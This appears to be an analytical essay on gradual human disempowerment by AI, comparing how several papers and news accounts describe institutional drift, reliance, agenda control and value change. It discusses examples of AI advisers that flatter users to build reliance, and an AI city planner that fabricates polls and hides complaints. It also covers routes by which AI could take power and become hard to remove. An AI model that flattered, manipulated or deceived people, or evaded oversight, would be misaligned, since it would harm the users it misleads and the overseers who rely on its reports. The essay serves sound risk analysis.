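In every row, the adviser's goal is to get as much approval as possible. If it answered plainly for months and then started to flatter after the company gave it a permanent memory, an observer might conclude that its values had drifted.

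Oberman also explains why a safety check at launch would not help. Suppose a regulator confirms that users follow the adviser only 1% of the time, so no message can shift behaviour by more than that. A rule that no message may shift behaviour by more than the user's current reliance will always hold, even when reliance is 90%, because it is true by definition.

Two other safeguards work better. A limit on reliance that the conversations cannot change restricts how much control the person can lose. Wiping the adviser's memory often enough removes its reason to build reliance. Both safeguards make the adviser less useful, and neither reverses the effects of advice already taken. Oberman adds that the people who enforce a limit also use AI, so his guarantee for one relationship may not extend to a whole society.

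### What the person could have secured alone

Oberman measures the loss as what the person could have achieved alone at the start minus what their behaviour now achieves, both judged by the goals they had at the start. The loss has three parts, shown here with invented numbers. Suppose a person could have achieved 100 alone. The adviser has steered them into a worse position, from which they could achieve only 85 alone, a loss of 15. They now follow the adviser so often that they could be sure of only 60 if it worked against them, a loss of another 25. But this adviser is fairly helpful, so their behaviour achieves 75, a gain of 15. The index is 15 + 25 − 15 = 25.

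With an excellent adviser, the same person might achieve 110. The index would then be −10, which is a gain, but the person could still be sure of only 60. Davidson would presumably be content with that, while Kulveit and colleagues would point to the fall from 100 to 60.

The result that more reliance never increases what a person can be sure of depends on the adviser being able to recommend anything the person could have done alone. That is reasonable for a chatbot. Other assumptions are more restrictive. The person can only obey or ignore the advice, which rules out hearing a recommended turn, guessing that there is traffic ahead and picking a third route. Oberman also assumes that approval rises with reliance. The ratings that Sharma and colleagues studied fit that assumption loosely, but nobody has measured how fast reliance grows or fades in real users.

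The assumption that helpful answers build no reliance conflicts with Oberman's own illustration, in which someone asks for driving directions, finds that they are usually right, stops checking, and a year later can't reconstruct the route alone. Good advice caused that reliance, without flattery. The general equation allows for this effect, but the worked example leaves it out. People could therefore come to rely heavily on an adviser that never tries to build reliance.

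Oberman holds fixed the person's goals, their skill at deciding alone, and the adviser's aim of winning approval, while the person's reliance and circumstances change. The argument therefore passes the fixed-AI test, but the adviser's aim was flawed from the start, because an adviser that cared only about the user's success would have no reason to send the less useful message. Oberman says that declining skill would add a loss that neither limits nor memory wipes would prevent. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* models a related loss, in which people who receive recommendations from AI agents put less effort into learning and so contribute less to what their community knows.

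### Who belongs to the deciding group

Alvin Moon and Benjamin Boudreaux of RAND, an American research institute, model group decisions in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (2026). They use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn their members' preferences into a decision. Their basic unit is the *decisive coalition*, a set of members who can settle a question if they agree. A decisive coalition is minimal if removing any one member would make it no longer decisive.

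A five-person committee that votes by majority shows how their three routes differ. Any three members can decide, so there are ten minimal coalitions.

- *Human disenfranchisement* removes people from the decision. If software takes over two of the seats' work and the seats disappear, any two of the remaining three people can decide.
- *AI enfranchisement* adds AI systems to the group. With four AI members there are nine votes and 126 minimal coalitions of five, only one of which consists entirely of people. With six AI members, the AI systems could outvote all the people.
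- *AI agenda control* leaves the voters alone and changes their options. If an AI system shortlists three of 20 proposals, the five people still hold every vote, but they can't choose any of the other 17, even unanimously.

Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are and who belongs to them. Agenda control is the hardest route to detect this way, because in the example the size and membership of the voting coalitions never change. Agenda control would also get around their recommendation of a minimum human presence in decisions about matters such as military force. An auditor would have to examine the rejected proposals too.

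Their model ends with a single minimal coalition that is decisive for every choice. That could describe very different societies. The coalition is everybody if decisions must be unanimous, a few rulers if power is concentrated, and AI systems if all humans have lost power. The measure of membership is therefore essential for telling these societies apart.

In RAND's interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might be unable to take power back from AI systems. The systems would have to decide to return it, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many organisations would be costly. The first reason depends on AI values, since systems that did what people asked would return power on request. The other two would apply even if the systems were perfectly obedient.

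The three routes change who decides and which options they see. None requires any member, whether a person or an AI system, to change goals, so the argument passes the fixed-AI test. It fails the fixed-institution test because it begins with organisations needing fewer people to make decisions.

Boudreaux says that he and his colleagues are developing "agency audits" to assess what each new AI model might do to human decision-making. One warning sign he suggests is a fall in how often people override AI recommendations. But the rate could also fall because the advice had improved. Auditors could plant some wrong recommendations and measure what share of them people catch. If people overrode the AI less often overall but kept catching the planted errors, they would still be exercising judgment.

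### When people's own values change

AI could also change what people want, which neither institutional drift nor AI value drift covers. Oberman calls this *utility drift* and leaves it for future work. In his model people end up with their "goals intact and hands tied", whereas under utility drift they would freely pursue a different goal.

Suppose a town council uses software to decide planning cases. At first, 70% of residents would prefer elected councillors to decide, and 30% are happy with the software. After ten years of using AI advisers for their own affairs, residents have grown used to delegating, and 70% are now happy with the software. Neither the council's practice nor the AI systems' values have changed. Societal alignment has risen from 30% to 70%, although residents have no more say than before. The fixed-AI and fixed-institution tests can't detect this, because the change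 would happen even if AI values and institutions were both held fixed. A third test, which holds people's values fixed, would detect it.

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* cites experiments in which AI changed people's views. In one, writing with an opinionated language model shifted people's views on policy. In another, short conversations with an AI system reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. These are changes in opinion over weeks or months, not in deeper values over years, and the drop in conspiracy beliefs was an improvement.

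The same paper, from Google DeepMind, models an AI assistant that holds back changes in its user's values. The assistant estimates the user's values and updates the estimate as the user changes, but the estimate always lags a little. The assistant's influence pulls the user towards this estimate, while changing circumstances pull the user the other way. With the model's default settings, and ignoring other people's influence, a user without an assistant trails circumstances by 20 times the distance circumstances move in each step, and a user with an assistant trails by 40 times that distance.

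The user is unlikely to notice. In this model, people use the assistant less when its picture of them looks out of date, but the picture lags behind them by only ten steps' worth of change. At the default speed, the user would keep relying on the assistant 99.8% of the time. The paper calls this a *trust trap*, and flattery makes it harder to escape because it hides part of the lag. The assistant's rule for serving the user stays the same throughout. However, the model assumes that there is a best set of values for any circumstances, and people who disagree about values would not accept that.

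It is hard to decide when a change in someone's values is a loss. Oberman's index measures people against the goals they started with, so it would record a loss for anyone who thought carefully, changed their mind and acted on it. Sharma and colleagues look for regret instead, but this identifies only people who have at least partly changed back. Most of the users who had adopted false beliefs with Claude's help still held them.

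An experiment could tell us more. It would give randomly chosen participants an AI adviser for a year, ask all participants about their values before and after, and then tell those with an adviser how their answers had changed compared with everyone else's. Those who still endorsed the change after learning where it came from would have good reason to say they had changed their minds for themselves.

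## How readers mix the two up

Institutions, AI systems, people's skills and people's values can all drift, and a short account of gradual disempowerment can easily blur the four together. Nobody seems to have asked readers what they took from such accounts, but one can compare the wording with the original argument and look for places where it could mislead readers.

Of the eight accounts here, two are news stories: The Decoder's *Study warns* (2025) and CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest* (2026). Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, adapted a Harvard lecture into *The Silent Consensus* (2026), an essay for his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. Three are research papers: *Memetic Capture* (2026), on AI and culture; Subramanyam Sahoo's *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*; and Sienicki and Sienicki's *How Could AI Eliminate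 Humanity?* (2026), on possible routes to catastrophe. The other two are risk categories, one from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which experts compile for policymakers, and one from Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025).

| Account | A phrase from it | What changes | AI values |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Decoder | "steadily erode human control over society's core systems" | People's hold on institutions | One sentence leaves this unclear |
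| CBS News | "allowing our skills and knowledge to deteriorate" | Skills, jobs, and citizens' leverage over the state | Stay the same |
| Ball | "the market may come to serve the demands of machines" | Markets, then government | Need not change, but matter at the end |
| *Memetic Capture* | "Misaligned culture produces misaligned politics" | Culture, politics and regulation | Unstated |
| *Policy myopia* | "reorientation of governance logic" | Institutions, their expertise, and people's values | Frozen while people's values move on |
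| Sienicki and Sienicki | "accumulated dependence rather than a single decisive incident" | People's ability to take decisions back | A separate route to the same end |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026*, "passive" loss of control | "over-reliance on AI for decision-making" | How much people rely on AI | Not part of the definition |
| Google DeepMind, "structural risks" | "harms that no human or AI intends" | Society's arrangements | A separate category |

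None of the eight makes a change in AI values a condition of gradual disempowerment. The mistakes come from looser wording around that point.

Readers most easily confuse leverage with skill. In the CBS News article, Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face warns that people who stop practising a task lose the ability to do it or to fix the system that replaced them. She recommends "strategic friction", meaning steps at which a person has to stay involved. Kulveit makes a point about leverage in the same article, that states need citizens to pay taxes and fight. Practice would help people keep their skills but would do little to keep states dependent on them. A toolmaker who practises every weekend keeps his skill but gains no leverage if no employer needs him, while a dockworker with an undemanding job has a good deal of leverage if no ship can unload without her.

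### Passive loss of control and structural risk

The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) distinguished two kinds of loss of control. In the active kind, AI systems behave in ways that undermine human control. In the passive kind, people delegate important decisions to systems that are "too opaque, complex, or fast" to oversee properly. The 2026 edition mentions passive loss of control in a footnote and describes it differently, as widespread AI adoption that weakens human control through over-reliance.

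The two descriptions suggest different remedies. A slower system that explained itself would help with the first problem but might not help with the second, because people can rely too heavily on a system they understand well. Neither description clearly covers lost leverage. The later one mentions reliance on AI for "other important societal functions", which could include an army or a tax base, but "over-reliance" sounds like an error of judgment. In Kulveit and colleagues' argument, however, the state relies on AI because it is cheaper and more obedient.

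The footnote also limits what the chapter's conclusions cover. The conclusion that loss of control becomes more likely if AI systems are misaligned refers to the active kind, so a reader who skips the footnote might conclude that well-aligned systems leave people in control. The 2026 report covers part of the passive kind under human autonomy, where much of the evidence concerns individuals, such as users of AI companions and people who accept a machine's suggestions too readily. It says these effects might add up across the economy and politics, but calls this "highly speculative" and notes that researchers cannot measure the total.

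Google DeepMind separates structural risks from misuse, misalignment and mistakes, and cites Kulveit and colleagues and Critch as examples of structural risks. Under its scheme, examining a model is enough to tell whether it is misaligned on a given input, because misalignment is a property of the model, but finding a structural risk requires examining how people use the model.

Google DeepMind defines structural risks partly by whether anyone intends the harm, which doesn't always show whether institutions or AI values are changing. A government that replaces its police with machines because it wants officers who never refuse intends part of the harm, even though the change is in an institution. The definition also requires that the harm develop slowly enough to leave "plenty of time to counteract it". But in Kulveit and colleagues' account, people's ability to resist shrinks over the years,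 so they may not be able to use that time. Google DeepMind leaves structural risks out of its plan, apart from noting that better alignment techniques would make solutions easier to carry out.

### One word for several kinds of alignment

Kulveit and colleagues also use "misaligned" ambiguously in the chapter titles on their website, such as "Misaligned Economy" and "Misaligned States". *Memetic Capture* has the same ambiguity. It describes a causal chain from misaligned culture to politics to economic regulation and then to faster AI adoption, which makes the culture worse. Its evidence is that recommendation algorithms have radicalised political debate and shifted elections, for which it cites a single work from 2014. Even if this evidence were stronger, it wouldn't show whether to change the algorithms or the incentives of the companies that run them.

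The word "misaligned" can cover several things without confusion if the writer says whose goals conflict with whose. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) applies it to both AI systems and AI companies, but specifies each time that a system's apparent goal differs from the intended one, or that the companies' goals differ from those of the communities they affect.

A retelling can also lose the distinction by dropping a clause. Kulveit and colleagues write that AI may pursue bad outcomes more aggressively "to the extent that these systems incentivise" them, where "these systems" are economies, states and cultures. According to The Decoder, the researchers say that AI systems "might also optimize for outcomes that don't match human preferences more aggressively." Without the condition, the AI seems to prefer those outcomes, when in the original a company or ministry was already rewarding them.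 The article does separate the two at the end, mentioning both hostile AI goals and the need to keep social systems guided by human values.

Readers can just as easily assume that a system that isn't misaligned must be good for people. Jay Chooi, who runs a company that tracks progress in robotics, told CBS News that AI could take over the world "just by continuing to do what it's supposed to do". His remark describes the fixed-AI version clearly, as long as readers ask who decides what the AI is supposed to do. In the article's example, a firm called Hammer Co. replaces its staff with robots because a competitor has done so and customers want the cheapest hammers.

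The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines misalignment as a tendency to act against the intentions of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole, depending on the context. By that definition, the hammer robots are aligned with the chief executive but may be misaligned with the town where the staff lived. An auditor who compared the robots' work with the chief executive's instructions would find nothing wrong.

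### Drift with no subject

Sahoo describes how visible emergencies take money and attention away from prevention, agencies lose the experts who could plan ahead, and AI systems keep applying the values of 2026 after people's values have changed. He recommends permanent forums where regions and generations debate their values. He writes, "Distributed contestation slows value drift," but doesn't specify whose values drift.

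Sahoo probably uses "drift" to mean the growing gap between people's values and those of AI systems. He can't mean a change in the systems' values, since he complains that they are frozen, and he probably doesn't mean a change in people's values, because he wants people to be free to revise them. Suppose people's values move one unit a year from 2026 to 2050 while the systems' values stay fixed, so that the gap reaches 24. If the forums updated the systems every four years, the gap would never exceed 4. If they instead persuaded people to change half as fast, it would reach 12. Both would slow the drift, but the second would do it by holding people back, which is close to the harm that worries Sahoo.

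The word "misaligned" can also mislead. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, systems that hold to users' past preferences "become progressively misaligned", which sounds like a change in the systems, although society is what changes. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) is clearer about who changes. It defines "epistemic drift" as people gradually adopting a machine's criteria and ways of reasoning. An editor who starts to judge articles by the score a program gives them would be an example, even if the program stayed the same.

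### From machine demand to machines' demands

Ball imagines a company that does almost everything without human labour and outcompetes firms that keep people involved. If this happened throughout the economy, he writes, the market might come to serve the demands of machines as much as those of people, or more.

In economics, demand is what buyers pay for, so a data centre demands electricity in the same way a bakery demands flour. Suppose households spend 70 of every 100 spent in an economy, and firms spend the other 30 on running AI systems. Later, total spending reaches 1,000, with households spending 100 and firms 900. Builders will then prioritise power stations over flats. The market serves machine demand in this sense even if no machine wants anything and firms make every purchase for their owners' benefit.

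In the next paragraph, Ball considers what might follow if the machines "held humans in high intrinsic regard". Here people's welfare depends on the machines' attitudes. The two ideas are compatible, but to get from the first to the second, owners and officials must stop directing the systems, which Ball describes as people taking their hands off the wheel. His story passes the fixed-AI test up to that point, after which whether people live well depends on AI values.

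A reader who confuses the two stages may conclude that benevolent machines would prevent disempowerment. Ball disagrees, comparing people under such machines to passengers in a very nice car who have no control over where it is going. He also writes that disempowerment scenarios don't require AI to rebel, and that even great progress on alignment might not prevent them. He leaves open whether a few people would keep power or everyone would lose it.

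### The same ending by different routes

In one of Google DeepMind's examples of misalignment, an AI system helps plan a new city. It decides that every neighbourhood should have the same layout, persuades the planners, fabricates polls showing public support and hides complaints. Its training had sometimes rewarded it for changing people's minds, and it had learned to distrust human oversight.

The same city could come about without any deception. Suppose the planning office buys software that finds the cheapest layout that meets the regulations, and the council, short of staff, stops holding public hearings. Every neighbourhood again looks the same, and the residents again had no say. Investigators would find the cause in the first city by examining the model and its records, but examining the model in the second wouldn't show them that the council had cancelled the hearings.

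Sienicki and Sienicki avoid this confusion by treating permanent disempowerment as an end point and listing different routes towards it, including AI systems with the wrong goals, harmful use by people, and competition. Blocking one route leaves the others open. On their gradual route, people transfer important decisions to AI, their influence declines, and then they lose any realistic way to get it back. They point out that delegation alone doesn't prove the last step, since people may still be able to replace the system.

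Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, also treat the two routes separately. They discuss models that fake good behaviour during training in one section, and gradual disempowerment, in which armies replace human operators because people are slower and cost more, in another.

Their best example for the second route is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty in September 1983 when a warning system reported five American missiles. He correctly judged it a false alarm. The satellites had registered sunlight on clouds as launches. If the Soviet Union had automated Petrov's job without changing the satellites, it would have lost the person who could reject a false warning.

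### What the wrong diagnosis costs

Suppose a government has 10,000 police officers and fears nothing so much as an order they won't carry out. If it told them to clear a peaceful crowd from the capital, 30% would refuse, and the operation needs 8,000. With 7,000 willing officers, the order fails. The government then replaces 850 officers a year with machines that each do one officer's work and follow every order. (These numbers are all invented.)

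Auditors worry that the machines' values might change, so every year they test the machines on the same 1,000 situations. The answers never change, and the auditors report that all is well. After three years there are 7,450 human officers, of whom 2,235 would refuse, which leaves 7,765 officers and machines, still too few. After four years there are 6,600 human officers, of whom 1,980 would refuse. The remaining 8,020 officers and machines are enough, so the public has lost its protection even though two-thirds of the force is still human.

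The auditors tested for changed values, but to see the danger they needed to count how many people would have to cooperate for the order to succeed. They could also have asked whether the machines *should* obey such an order, since a machine that refused would restore the protection. But a test for changed values won't lead auditors to that question if the machines have obeyed every order from the start.

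The opposite mistake is to protect people's role while the models get worse. Suppose another country requires a human official to sign every decision on welfare benefits, forbids layoffs in the benefits office and makes voting easier. The officials use an AI adviser on 100,000 cases a year. It gives bad advice in 5% of them and the officials catch half of the errors, so 2,500 people a year get a wrong decision. The supplier then retrains the adviser to sound warmer because the officials found it cold.

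This change has some basis in research. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers found that language models fine-tuned to sound warm or empathetic became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as validating false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice. They still scored about the same on benchmarks as more reliable models. If the adviser's error rate rises by 20 points to 25% and officials still catch half of the errors, wrong decisions rise from 2,500 to 12,500.

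No official has lost a job, no citizen has lost a vote, and a person still signs every decision. But human oversight can miss a system's biases or reinforce them, as *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* warns. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* proposes a tax on AI use, but that would leave the advice just as bad. Voters could demand a change only if someone noticed the errors, which the supplier's benchmarks would not reveal.

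The office needed to test each new version on a sample of its own past cases before adopting it, and it needed the right to keep the old version. That check would have taken little effort, but it would not have helped the country with the automated police, where every version behaved the same.

### Four questions for any account

1. **What is changing?** Find the subject of "drift", "erode" or "misaligned". It may be a market, a ministry, a model, a worker's skill or what people want. If the writer gives no subject, try each one and see which makes sense of the rest.
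2. **Aligned with whom?** The hammer robots served their owner. An account that calls AI "aligned" without naming anyone hasn't yet said whether workers, citizens or rulers have anything to fear.
3. **What happens if one side stays as it is?** Apply the fixed-AI and fixed-institution tests. If the account passes the fixed-AI test, ask also whether the AI's original values were good.
4. **What could someone measure to see it happening, and would the proposed remedy change that measurement?** For the police force it was the number of people who would have to cooperate, and for the benefits office the errors each new version made on old cases.
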